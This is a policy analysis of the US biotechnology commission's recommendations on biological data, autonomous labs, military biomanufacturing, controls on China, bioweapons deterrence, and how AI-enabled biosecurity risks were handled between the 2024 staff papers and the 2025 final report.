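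OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, is the project closest to the Commission's loop. According to Berkeley Lab, scientists at four national laboratories plan to use robots to produce very large biological datasets, train general-purpose models on them, and eventually have AI agents manage whole investigations. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), one of the four, describes systems that combine old data with new results and adjust as they go. The project was only beginning its work on models in early 2026, so it is too early to know whether the loop will be as fast as its supporters expect.

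Funding for cloud laboratories has exceeded what the Commission recommended. In 2025 NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of them. In 2026 it announced a $400 million investment, with the first $380 million going to 20 teams. That is almost five times the Commission's figure, although the network serves science and engineering generally.

In October 2026, NIH joined the Department of Energy and Biohub, a biomedical research organization, to pool and standardize data for models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment (NIH, 2026). These models resemble the Commission's digital twin. NIH calls the data "SI-ready," for "super intelligence," while the Commission used the term "AI-ready."

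The government has made less clear progress toward a single point of entry for data. Before the White House's announcement in July 2026, Just Security found no unified federal mechanism for coordinating the collection of biological data or checking its quality. The Genesis platform may provide shared access, but it will be of limited use to biologists if its datasets still follow different rules, the problem the Commission wanted NIST to solve.

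The new programs may also compete with older ones for money. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Any such diversion could end some of the ordinary experiments that supply the models with data.

### Keeping bulk data from China

In recommendation 4.2a, the Commission asks Congress to keep China from obtaining "bulk and sensitive biological data" from the United States. It complains that China uses public data from around the world while closing its own collections to foreigners. It also fears that the Chinese government could link individuals to their genetic information, and that military researchers could use the data to develop weapons or enhance soldiers.

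The recommendation has no budget because it relies on existing rules. A 2024 executive order restricts certain transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to countries of concern, and a law passed that year restricts data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries. The Commission wants Congress to question the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission about enforcement, and to add powers if necessary. Congressional attention matters because a later president could revoke the order.

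The Commission defines sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. It wants Congress to keep reviewing which types qualify, since researchers once thought gut microbe data was harmless but later found that it can identify individuals. The definition protects privacy well but does little to protect an American lead in AI. Much of the data that biological design tools need, such as protein structures and plant genomes, does not identify anyone and is available in open databases. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model on the Protein Data Bank without breaking the 2024 rules.

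Closing such databases would seriously hinder American scientists, who use them too. A country can value its data highly and still share most of them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also calls high-quality data "a strategic national asset," but connects this with detecting diseases and developing treatments faster, and treats publicly available data as necessary for training models.

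### Data that could be dangerous in anyone's hands

Biological data can be an asset, which loses some of its value when a rival gets it, or a hazard, which anyone could misuse, including an American. The genomes of a million Americans might help a Chinese drug company, but they would be of little use to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Measurements of how mutations affect a virus's spread could help that person greatly, yet they fall outside the Commission's definition of sensitive data because they don't identify anyone. Banning Chinese access to those measurements would block a vaccine researcher in Shanghai without preventing misuse by someone in the United States.

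The Commission proposes no limits, in its chapter on data, research and safety, on the pathogen data that developers use to train AI models. It says that safeguards on the Web of Biological Data should be "proportionate to the sensitivity of the data," and its examples of sensitive data are medical records, human genomes and trade secrets such as farm yields. It asks for "special consideration" for functional data, which describe what a biological system does, because they give key insights into biology, but it doesn't mention that functional data on viruses may also be the most dangerous kind. Its standards could make the problem slightly worse, because a laboratory that measured thousands of viral mutations with federal money would have to publish the raw results in a form suited to AI unless it obtained an exemption.

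Others had begun to propose limits. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a paper by Carter and Wheeler for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggested that developers leave virus and toxin data out of training sets and that institutions manage access to newly generated data. In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the safety of early genetic engineering. The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access controls at each level.

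| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms | Managed, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
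| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones, for families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code where the data is stored and take away only results that had passed a safety check. Health researchers in England already analyze patient records this way, though not to train large AI models. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it.

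The evidence that such data matter comes from two AI models whose developers left out some viral data. ESM3, which designs proteins, did worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with genomes, predicted poorly for human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it recovered some of the missing ability and became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Excluding data therefore reduces a model's abilities, but anyone who has the data and the model can partly reverse the effect. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a reason to control data before developers can get them.

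Their plan, however, covers only new data, and the viral sequences already online will stay there. It therefore depends on future functional measurements adding much more than sequences alone. This is plausible, since a genome doesn't directly reveal how a virus behaves in a body, but they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If models keep getting better at this, the levels will need to be revised. The plan would also fail if other leading countries kept publishing what the United States restricted.

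Outbreaks pose another difficulty because that is when scientists need data most urgently. The plan lifts the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help vaccine developers, but it would also release data on a dangerous virus when laboratories were producing the most. If officials took weeks to approve the exception, the restrictions could lead to deaths.

Controls on a small set of new data seem worth trying. Computing power and programming skill are now widely available, but functional data on dangerous viruses still come from costly experiments by specialists, so a rule would need to cover relatively few sources. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues for governing biological data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a Nuclear Threat Initiative framework that would instead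 limit access to AI tools according to their risk. The two approaches could work together, since limiting access to a tool doesn't stop someone else from training a model on open data.

The same technology can restrict data to protect a national advantage or to prevent misuse. Just Security proposes a federal portal with open, controlled and highly restricted tiers, where researchers also bring their algorithms to the data. It would reserve specially commissioned datasets for vetted American researchers and companies, mainly to protect a national advantage. The Commission's Web of Biological Data would have access controls from the start, so Congress could have it screen for both risks. Congress would need to make danger a reason for restricting data, alongside privacy and commercial value, and apply that test to American users as well as Chinese ones.

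## Biotechnology for the US military and controls on China

The Commission's plan to slow China down includes keeping data from it. Most of the plan's other measures are in the third pillar, on defense, which also covers how the US military should use biotechnology. Five of the pillar's ten recommendations concern supplies and training for the armed forces, four concern hostile uses by other countries, and one concerns ethics. Two more controls on China, a ban on certain suppliers and a reform of investment review, are in the pillar on the private sector.

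### Supplying the armed forces

The Commission's case for military biotechnology starts with a shortage of ammunition. The United States needs more than a month to produce the artillery shells that Ukraine uses in three days. The Commission warns that in a war with China, the US military would run out of its preferred munitions within days. It proposes to address the shortage partly by making the chemicals in munitions in the United States, using engineered microbes that feed on sugar or corn.

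The commission asks Congress for at least $762 million over five years for the Distributed Bioindustrial Manufacturing Program, which the Pentagon started in 2024. The program helps companies build commercial plants for products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel, ship coatings and textiles for uniforms. In its first phase, 34 companies received planning grants totaling just over $60 million. In the second, the Pentagon intended to award up to $100 million per company, but Congress had not given the program its own budget line, so officials could have moved the money elsewhere. The $762 million would pay for only seven awards of the maximum size.

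*Defense Industrial Base*, a February 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the Pentagon's spending on three biotechnology initiatives at $965.2 million from fiscal year 2020 through 2025. The program that the Commission wants to expand received the least, $126.1 million. BioMADE, a public-private partnership that is setting up a network of pilot plants, received $557.2 million, and an Army-led research program for all the services received $281.9 million. According to GAO, the Pentagon plans to end two of the three initiatives after fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although much of the planned infrastructure is still years from operating.

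Army scientists are trying to grow explosives that are more compact and powerful than conventional ones. The Air Force is developing a cement made with bacteria for landing strips and roads at forward bases, and the Navy is working on engineered spider silk for body armor. GAO relied largely on Pentagon officials for its account of the benefits, so its findings are better evidence about spending than about results. The Pentagon is also developing a mobile system to make items such as food rations. Some of the Commission's predictions go well beyond these projects. It says platoons will be able to make food, munitions and medicines at the front with equipment that could fit in a backpack.

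Manufacturing plants need customers, so the Commission wants the Pentagon to use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist at scale if it meets an agreed price and specification. The Pentagon would also test offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy a particular company's future output. Both would apply to goods such as bio-based concrete and products that break down toxic chemicals on military bases. The Commission says products under advance commitments should be competitive on cost, schedule and performance. This protects taxpayers, but new processes are often expensive at first, so the condition could exclude some of the companies that most need a guaranteed buyer.

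Military specifications are another obstacle. They are supposed to allow any manufacturing method, but in practice only traditional manufacturing can meet many of them. The Commission wants the Pentagon to publish guidance on how companies can prove that a biological product is good enough, and it wants GAO to look for bias in the process.

These measures would address a real weakness in supply, but the Commission doesn't show that microbes are the best way to fix it. An ordinary domestic chemical plant would also free the military from a Chinese supplier, and the recommendation on manufacturing doesn't compare the costs of the two approaches. The argument for biology is stronger where it offers a better material, or a way to make something near the front, than where it only moves production to the United States.

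### Training, war games and intelligence

The Commission also wants people in national security to know more about biology. The Pentagon would train staff who deal with biological threats, and intelligence officers would take courses on how the field is changing. Customs officers, airport security staff and the FBI would learn to handle cases involving biological samples or illegal technology transfers. Five intelligence and security agencies would periodically tell Congress what resources they need to analyze such threats, and what other work would suffer if they shifted resources to this analysis.

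Under recommendation 3.3c, the Pentagon would include emerging biotechnology in its war games. The Commission suggests a scenario in which biotechnology has improved soldiers' performance. War games cost less than factories and can expose gaps in planning, but a game that assumes enhanced soldiers cannot show whether anyone will be able to produce them. Giordano (2025) notes in *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* that the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon biotechnology strategy that covers war games and training.

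### Four controls on China

The Commission's four main controls apply to different transactions, and different officials would run them.

| Control | What triggers it | Who decides | Limits the Commission acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment rules (3.3a) | An American invests in a listed type of biotechnology in a country of concern | Congress sets the rules; the Treasury collects the notices | The government knows too little about current investments to make informed policy |
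| Export controls (3.3b) | A company sells a specific, highly sophisticated item to any buyer in China | The Commerce Department | Know-how and data escape controls, and controls on equipment buy little time |
| Supplier ban (2.5b) | A company that works with certain US agencies uses a listed Chinese supplier | The Pentagon and Commerce, through existing lists; the president for other suppliers | Companies need time to end contracts, and other suppliers may cost more |
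| Investment review (2.5c) | A foreign company buys or invests in a sensitive US business | An interagency committee led by the Treasury | The committee has limited staff time and data |

The United States and 41 other countries coordinate export controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons through an association called the Australia Group. Officials mostly judge each sale by who is buying and why. But a buyer can lie about the purpose or pass the equipment to someone else, and the Commission acknowledges that companies and governments are getting around the controls. A country-wide rule would apply to every buyer in that country, as the rules on advanced chips do.

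Controls on equipment would not stop the spread of know-how and data, which don't have to be shipped. They would also fail if European or Japanese manufacturers sold China the same machines, so allies would have to adopt them too. Small American companies could lose customers they need to survive, and the Commission would compensate them with access to its proposed investment fund. The Commission asks the Commerce Department to drop any control that stops working. It names no item to control and asks the department only to "consider" such rules, which seems appropriate given how many conditions would have to hold for the controls to work.

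The proposed investment rules are weaker than their title suggests. The Commission says Congress must ensure that US capital does not support certain Chinese biotechnologies, but it proposes only mandatory notification. An investor could tell the Treasury about a deal and then complete it. After a year, the Treasury would report to Congress, which could consider screening or banning some investments. Collecting information first is sensible because about 20% of transactions involving US investment in China don't report a value. A ban might still achieve little. The Commission says Beijing gives its favored companies generous subsidies, so they could probably replace American money more easily than the contacts and management advice that come with it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a December 2025 law on outbound investment does not list biotechnology but lets the Treasury add categories.

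The supplier ban is meant to prevent the transfer of sensitive data to the Chinese state and a sudden loss of supplies if Beijing orders its companies to stop selling. It would apply to companies that work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services. Including the health department would extend the ban well beyond defense contractors, to companies that make vaccines and medicines. The banned suppliers would include companies on two existing lists, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organizations. The president could also name any other company "of national security concern." This would let the government act quickly against a new threat, but a drug maker planning a ten-year supply contract couldn't be sure which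 suppliers would remain legal. Congress has since enacted a version of the ban.

Investment review works in the other direction, on money coming into the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign takeovers and some smaller investments for risks to national security. The Commission finds four gaps in its powers:

- It relies on lists of critical technologies that agencies update too rarely.
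- It cannot review a foreign company that builds a new site from scratch, or a joint venture that leaves control in American hands.
- It doesn't have to consider whether a series of small deals is giving one country control of a market.
- For many transactions, it examines allies in the same way as adversaries, which uses up its time.

In 2022, the Chinese company Fufeng bought 370 acres near an Air Force base in North Dakota, and CFIUS concluded that it had no jurisdiction. Under the Commission's reform, the committee could review new sites and minority joint ventures when a country of concern was involved, and the Treasury could flag technologies missing from the lists. Allies with similar safeguards would get faster reviews. The reform would close the gap that Fufeng used. It would have helped less in the Huafon case, where officials had already set conditions on the sale of DuPont's business,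 but those conditions failed.

Of the four controls, the supplier ban is the most likely to work, because the US government can decide on its own which suppliers its contractors use. Export controls are the least likely to work, because biotechnology has few of the chokepoints they depend on.

### AI in the Commission's picture of war

AI is prominent in the Commission's descriptions of future war, but the ten defense recommendations barely mention it, and none is mainly about it. They include AI among several technologies that staff should understand and war games should cover, and they use the Pentagon's principles for the ethical use of AI as a model for principles on biotechnology.

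The Commission's most dramatic description is of human-machine teaming, in which soldiers and AI systems work as a unit. It says China is investing heavily in this for military use and warns of "genetically enhanced PLA [Chinese military] super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence." In this scenario, brain-computer implants would let these soldiers decide and attack before American commanders could respond.

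The evidence for super soldiers is thin. The Commission points to Chinese research on the genetics of intelligence, to the Communist Party's calls for "population improvement," and to a Chinese scientist who produced gene-edited babies in 2018. He was trying to make the babies more resistant to infection, and he briefly went to prison for editing their genes. None of this shows that China has a program to create soldiers by gene editing. If China began one now, scientists would first have to learn which genes to change, and the children would then need about eighteen years to reach fighting age. Implants in adults would avoid that delay, but the Commission describes no working device that makes a soldier decide faster or better. It does document that China is funding research in these areas and wants military uses for it.

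AI-assisted weapons are a more plausible danger, but the Commission again relies on imagined cases, such as an untraceable pathogen and microbes that quietly weaken roads and bridges. It suggests that AI could help adversaries develop such weapons. It says attackers' capabilities could be "orders of magnitude" greater than in the past, but calls those capabilities theoretical. These passages can justify investigating the danger, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on it because they don't estimate how much AI adds to what a trained team could already do.

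### BioCATALYST

The most detailed plan for combining AI and biology in defense came from a study the Commission paid for, the *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report's main proposal is a national research network called BioCATALYST that would connect AI models, large datasets and automated laboratories, mainly to develop new biological materials for the military. The network would not cover medicine, agriculture or traditional biodefense.

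The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, would lead the network. The Department of Energy would help build centers for data and computing, while the health department and the National Science Foundation would develop the laboratories. Universities and companies would take part mainly in the unclassified work, and people with clearances would use a separate classified level. The network would start with known military needs so that it could show results early, and take on more exploratory research later.

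The National Academies estimate that the network would take eight to ten years to mature, and they give no total cost because it depends too much on which existing facilities the network could use. After three years, the network would have its basic infrastructure, first databases and a demonstration that the parts work together. This schedule is realistic for a large research program, but it doesn't fit the Commission's claim that the country has three years to act.

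The study's first recommendation was for the Commission to propose BioCATALYST to Congress. The Commission gave the network a page in its final report and said its own conclusions reflected many of the study's, but did not include the network among its 49 recommendations. The Commission asked civilian agencies to do much of the same work through measures such as the Web of Biological Data and the cloud laboratories.

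The study deals with misuse more carefully than the Commission's defense chapter does. Under its plan, the network would test AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and assess the risks of its datasets. It would use the results to decide who gets access and on what terms. Under "structured access," a user sends requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can refuse a dangerous request or cut the user off. The network would also check users' identities, use AI to improve gene synthesis screening, and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of running the riskiest algorithms only in restricted or classified settings.

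A fixed percentage of the network's budget would pay for work on ethical, legal, social and environmental concerns. The government's genome research institute has set aside 5% of its outside research funding for similar purposes since the mid-1990s. Separately, federal agencies would hold exercises at least once a year to test whether they could identify who was behind a biological attack.

The National Academies acknowledge that these safeguards are imperfect. Protections built into a model are fragile, especially once outsiders can download it. Testing models before release is a new science, and a test may miss a real danger or report one that isn't there. A person can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but may need a laboratory to check whether a molecule or organism designed by AI does what the model predicts. This is awkward for a network led by the military and intelligence agencies,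 because its scientists might have to make something dangerous to learn whether a design was dangerous.

### Biological weapons and deterrence

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile. It led the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the whole class of weapons. The Commission supports that ban without reservation and says the United States "does not and will not have" an offensive program. It also cites the State Department, which has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs that violate the treaty, but only that Chinese military-related research may violate it.

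The Commission rules out retaliation in kind and argues that mastering biotechnology would be the best deterrent, because the country could then stop an attack, detect it early or limit the damage. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because an enemy has less reason to attack if the attack will probably fail. The alternative is deterrence by punishment, which need not involve biological weapons but does require knowing whom to punish. The National Academies consider that difficult, especially as lone attackers need less help and fewer resources. Denial can work even if the attacker stays hidden.

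But the claim is much broader than the evidence for it. Sensors that recognize an unfamiliar pathogen and factories that can quickly make a vaccine against it would reduce what an attacker could hope to gain, while better rocket propellant and body armor would not. The Commission says the Pentagon should deploy such sensors, yet none of its ten defense recommendations would fund them. It left biodefense as a whole to other bodies. So its deterrent depends heavily on programs outside its plan, and a country could lead the world in industrial biotechnology and still be easy to attack.

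Denial also has to work fast. If an attack kills thousands of people before a vaccine is ready, an enemy may regard it as a success. A terrorist who mainly wants to cause panic could be satisfied with much less.

The Commission argues that a ban on weapons no longer covers every harmful use of biotechnology. In recommendation 3.1a, it says Congress must direct the Pentagon to define ethical principles for military use, after consulting industry, academics, civil society and local communities. It suggests that the principles cover technology that could affect the environment and efforts to improve soldiers' performance, including rules on informed consent, whether a change can be reversed, and changes that soldiers' children could inherit. By July 2025, both chambers' defense bills had language on ethical guidelines, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC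 defense policy bills* (2025).

The Commission doesn't say what the principles should be. Consent will be the hardest question, because soldiers may find it difficult to refuse a treatment that their commander wants the whole unit to take. Clear limits on irreversible or inheritable changes would protect soldiers better than a general promise to respect American values. If a rival ever started an enhancement program, these limits would also give the Pentagon a reason not to copy it.

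### When defense looks like offense

The main objection to relying on biological mastery for deterrence is the security dilemma. When one country strengthens its defenses, a rival may take this as preparation for an attack and respond in a way that leaves both less safe. The problem is worse in biology because defensive and offensive research can involve the same pathogens and experiments. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive work, and Malet (2012) writes that governments caught in the dilemma stepped up defensive research after signing it, just as genetic engineering was emerging.

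The most contentious work is threat assessment, in which scientists study how someone might turn a microbe into a weapon, so that they can prepare countermeasures. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide gray area between permitted and banned research, and says threat assessment is less convincing as defense than preparing hospitals or tracking outbreaks. The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* warns that such research could start a new arms race, and that thieves could steal the new pathogens it produces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that secrecy adds to the suspicion, because outsiders can't tell what the scientists intend.

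This objection does not apply to most of the Commission's military program, since nobody is likely to mistake a plant that makes runway cement for a biological weapons factory. It applies more to BioCATALYST, even though traditional biodefense is outside its scope. The Commission distrusts China partly because the Chinese government has removed the barriers between civilian and military research and uses nominally private companies for state purposes. A Chinese official could say something similar about a partly classified network in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies work with American universities and biotechnology companies. The comparison would be unfair in important ways, since American companies can refuse to join and Congress oversees the agencies, but suspicious officials might not give those differences much weight.

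Public statements can increase foreign suspicion. Giordano, who directs a center at the Pentagon's National Defense University, recommends deterrence plans that include biotechnology in "both offensive and defensive domains." He was expressing his own view and may have meant sensors or enhanced soldiers, but a foreign analyst looking for signs of a weapons program would probably notice the word "offensive."

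Defenders of the Commission's approach can reply that American restraint has not made others disarm. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program, Biopreparat, even though the United States had already destroyed its stockpile. A rival that wants these weapons may build them whatever the United States does. Giving up defensive research would leave Americans vulnerable without making that rival less dangerous.

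The Soviet Union continued its program partly because it falsely believed that American biodefense was a cover for weapons work, which supports the objection. But the case also supports the reply, since a sincere American renunciation failed to correct that belief.

The reply is convincing for most defenses, such as airport sensors, which can't infect anyone. Vaccines are a little more ambiguous because an attacker would want to protect its own troops, but they are valuable enough to the public to justify the risk of misunderstanding. The reply is weakest for secret experiments that create new dangers in order to study them. The knowledge gained from those experiments has to justify both the chance of an accident or theft and the effect on a rival's plans.

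To address this dilemma, the National Academies recommend that the Pentagon, with the State Department, adopt transparency measures to show that its biotechnology work complies with the convention. None of the Commission's ten defense recommendations includes such measures. Its ethical principles could serve this purpose if the Pentagon extended them to threat assessment and published a list of experiments it would never do. Outside scientists with security clearances could check classified projects against the list. This wouldn't satisfy a determined skeptic in Beijing, because the convention has no inspectors and some details must stay secret so that attackers can't use them.

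## How AI risk was handled, from the 2024 papers to the 2025 report

In January 2024, the Commission's staff proposed an independent group to assess AI models used in biology, a forerunner of the National Academies' plan to test AI models before release. In the final report, fifteen months later, the commissioners turned this into a general proposal on biotechnology safety and did not mention testing AI models. The report kept most of the staff's other ideas in some form, but the ideas about risk mostly lost their connection to AI, even as the evidence that AI could help with misuse was getting stronger.

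### The misuse pillar and the four papers

The Commission's interim report of December 2023 divided its future work into three pillars: preparing the government for "the age of biology," speeding up innovation, and protecting against misuse while promoting norms for responsible use. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) quote the commissioners' plans for the third pillar. The commissioners intended to look for ways to codify good practice in gene synthesis screening and in the safeguards that manufacturers build into DNA synthesizers. They also mentioned testing wastewater for early signs of an outbreak.

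In the final report, misuse is no longer a pillar and gets a single, though ambitious, recommendation. The commissioners added pillars for the private sector, defense, the workforce and allies but did not keep one for safety, although counting headings is a crude way to measure priorities.

The four staff papers on AIxBio came out a month after the interim report. NSCEB's *White Paper 1* (2024) introduces the two types of model, LLMs and biological design tools. NSCEB's *White Paper 2* (2024) gives examples of their use, many in health, where the United States has invested most. The third paper is about risk and the fourth about policy. The staff wrote all four with advice from the commissioners. But they described the policy options only as ideas under consideration, so the Commission had not committed to them before dropping or changing them.

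In the first paper, the staff name three key risks of AIxBio, starting with the risk that the United States fails to use AI and loses ground to its competitors. The other two are that inaccurate models waste laboratory time and that someone uses AI to help create and spread a harmful biological agent. The staff don't say that they ranked the three.

The Commission did, however, sponsor a workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), where participants discussed the potential for misuse and the consequences of investing or not investing in the technology.

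### Tool, skill and intent

NSCEB's *White Paper 3* (2024) proposes that policymakers judge the risk of AI in biology by the type of tool someone is using, their laboratory skill, and whether they mean well. The staff combined the first two factors in a table, which is simplified here.

| User | With an LLM | With a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Might wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | No current concern, because the tools are too hard to use |
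| Expert | No current concern | Might design more harmful pathogens or ones that evade screening, with a small chance of doing harm by accident |

The staff therefore worried most about a skilled person with a specialized tool. This was a useful correction to public debate at the time, which was mostly about chatbots. A safeguard that keeps a chatbot from answering an amateur does nothing to stop an expert who runs a design tool on a private computer.

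The table doesn't include intent. The staff acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine, and pointed out that a well-meaning scientist could also cause harm by trusting a model trained on incomplete data. Developers usually can't see what a user intends, so in practice a rule about intent has to rely on who the user is and what they ask for, which developers can check.

The paper's best-known finding is that LLMs did not yet make it significantly more likely that someone would create a biological weapon. The staff were referring to the models of January 2024. They reasoned that LLMs did not provide information beyond what was already on the internet and could not replace the hands-on training that laboratory work requires. They cited an article in Foreign Policy and an experiment by the research organization RAND.

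The first reason is weaker than it looks, because uplift doesn't require new information. A person who could eventually find and understand fifty papers may still gain a great deal from a system that picks out the right three and explains them. The staff themselves wrote that LLMs could quickly gather and summarize biological information and help troubleshoot experiments, which is a form of uplift even if all the information is public.

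The staff acknowledged that few studies had measured whether particular models could lead to real harm, and that much of the available information came from proofs of concept. Researchers had used design tools to generate sequences that looked risky on a computer, but had not shown that the results would be dangerous in reality. The staff recommended early guardrails for LLMs, before the models became more sophisticated, and a "dynamic approach" to the various risks.

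### What became of the eleven options

NSCEB's *White Paper 4* sets out eleven policy options. Seven would promote innovation, two would create oversight of AI models, and two would assess the future. Three of the eleven have clear successors in NSCEB's final report, seven appear there in a changed form, and one has no counterpart among the report's 49 recommendations.

| Option in January 2024 | Nearest match in the final report | Result |
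|---|---|---|
| Central office for biological data | Web of Biological Data and data standards (4.1a, 4.1b) | Kept, with a shared data system in place of the office |
| National network of cloud laboratories | The same (4.1d) | Kept |
| Analysis of where the US stands against rivals in AIxBio | Office of Global Competition Analysis (1.3a) | Kept, and widened to other critical technologies |
| Supercomputing reserved for AIxBio | Centers for Biotechnology (4.3a) | Changed to shared access |
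| Pilot program offering computing, models and data for AI in biology | Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | Changed; some functions moved into the data system |
| AIxBio consortium of government, industry and academia | National Biotechnology Coordination Office (1.1a) | Changed to an economic development consortium |
| AIxBio working group with close allies | International norms and standards (6.2a) | Changed to cover biotechnology in general |
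| Defense "sandbox" to try out uses of AI in biology | Proposed safety body (4.4a) | Changed to a sandbox for testing safety measures |
| Independent group to assess the risks of AI models | Proposed safety body (4.4a) | Changed to general risk assessment |
| Yearly intelligence assessment of AIxBio risks | Intelligence resources (3.3d) | Changed to periodic briefings about resources |
| Publication standards for potentially harmful algorithms | None | Absent |

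The data option expanded the most. In January 2024, the staff wanted an office to make agencies coordinate their data collections. In June, they argued in NSCEB's *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data* (2024) that more data might not be enough without common standards. In the 2025 report, the commissioners proposed both a shared data system and common standards, and made preparing data for AI an explicit goal.

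The proposal for a competition analysis was still modeled on a Senate bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, but its purpose changed. In 2024 the staff wanted the analysis partly so that the government could "appropriately calibrate" its oversight of AIxBio without giving up a competitive advantage. In the final report, the office would study the country's technological strengths and dependencies more broadly and help agencies with forecasting.

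Of the options that survived into the final report, the independent group changed the most. Under the 2024 proposal, NIST would have consulted the intelligence agencies in setting up and overseeing a group of outside experts in biology and computer science. The group would have tailored each assessment to the type of AI model and the biological risk, and worked quickly enough not to delay research. In the final report, a new federal body would look for weaknesses across biotechnology, with laboratory tests of "equipment and advanced tools." That phrase could include AI models, but the commissioners don't say so, and they set no test that a model would have to pass.

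The commissioners don't explain the change in their discussion of safety. After a group of senators published a plan for AI policy in May 2024, the Commission still planned to include ongoing risk assessments in its recommendations, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan Driving US Innovation*. The commissioners may have seen no need for a second group because NIST already had an AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Politics may also have influenced them. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, although the commissioners still include that order in a diagram of current biosecurity efforts.

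There is a reasonable case for leaving AI out of the safety body's mandate. An organism is equally dangerous whether or not its designer used AI, and a rule written around one kind of model may be obsolete within two years. A body responsible for all of biotechnology could address risks from any source within the field. But it would start with many other duties, including laboratory inspections and the rules on dangerous pathogens. Testing AI models takes rare skills and expensive computing, and an agency is unlikely to build up either unless Congress tells it to.

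The intelligence option lost its AI focus too. Under the 2024 version, agencies would have worked with scientists from universities and companies to publish an annual unclassified assessment of AIxBio threats and possible countermeasures, perhaps with a classified annex. The briefings in the final report cover what the agencies need to study biotechnology threats, mainly those from foreign adversaries. Congress had already required an intelligence strategy on that subject in the defense law for fiscal year 2025, which may have made another mandate seem unnecessary. Even so, a public assessment would have let outside scientists correct mistakes, which they can't do with a closed briefing.

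The missing option was about publishing computer code. Agencies, AI developers and scientific journals would have agreed on guidance for publishing models that someone could use to do harm, and on guardrails for models open to the public. The proposed safety body could write such guidance under its general duty to develop best practices, but the commissioners don't ask it to. The omission matters more for biological design tools than for commercial chatbots, because academic groups build many of the design tools and put them online for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw them afterward.

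The final report still describes AI as a danger. The commissioners warn that AI could help adversaries cause "quiet and unstoppable chaos," and they say biosecurity rules must adapt to AI-designed proteins, but they propose no measure aimed at the models themselves. They do not appear to have returned to the subject since. The three discussion papers in NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025* are on the future of science, competition with China and regulation.

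### What the biosecurity organizations asked for

Four organizations responded jointly to the interim report and the fourth paper in April 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. They praised the Commission's work and supported most of its options. Their main complaint was that the Commission hadn't said in the options which risks mattered most.

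Hopkins and colleagues wanted the Commission to give priority to pandemics, and particularly to guard against AI that makes it easier to bring back viruses that no longer circulate or to create new or more dangerous ones. They argued that controls on this narrow set of risks would let the great majority of AI work in biology go ahead unobstructed. This is a good answer to the fear that safety rules would slow American innovation, if regulators can keep the set narrow.

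The organizations' most important request was mandatory testing. Developers of models with significant potential for misuse would have to evaluate them and red-team them, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results. A federal agency would audit the tests and tell Congress what powers it needed to act on a bad result. They doubted that any agency had the authority to do this. The Commission recommended neither the tests nor the audits.

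The organizations got more of what they wanted on gene synthesis. They wanted a law that made companies screen every customer and order, covered the makers of synthesis machines, and required buyers to use only suppliers that screen. In the final report, the commissioners agree with the central point that screening should be enforceable. They criticize the existing standards for being voluntary and would give enforcement to the new safety body, but they don't spell out duties for buyers or machine makers.

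The organizations supported a national network of cloud laboratories, but they pointed out that these remote laboratories reduce the skill needed to do an experiment and that operators have limited ways to verify what is in the samples they receive. They asked for checks on users, verification of samples and records of completed experiments before the network opened, or at least alongside it. The Commission's Recommendation 4.1d adopts the idea of a network and sets out three phases of planning and grants, but it includes none of these safeguards. The National Science Foundation is now funding such a network, so it would have to impose the safeguards itself.

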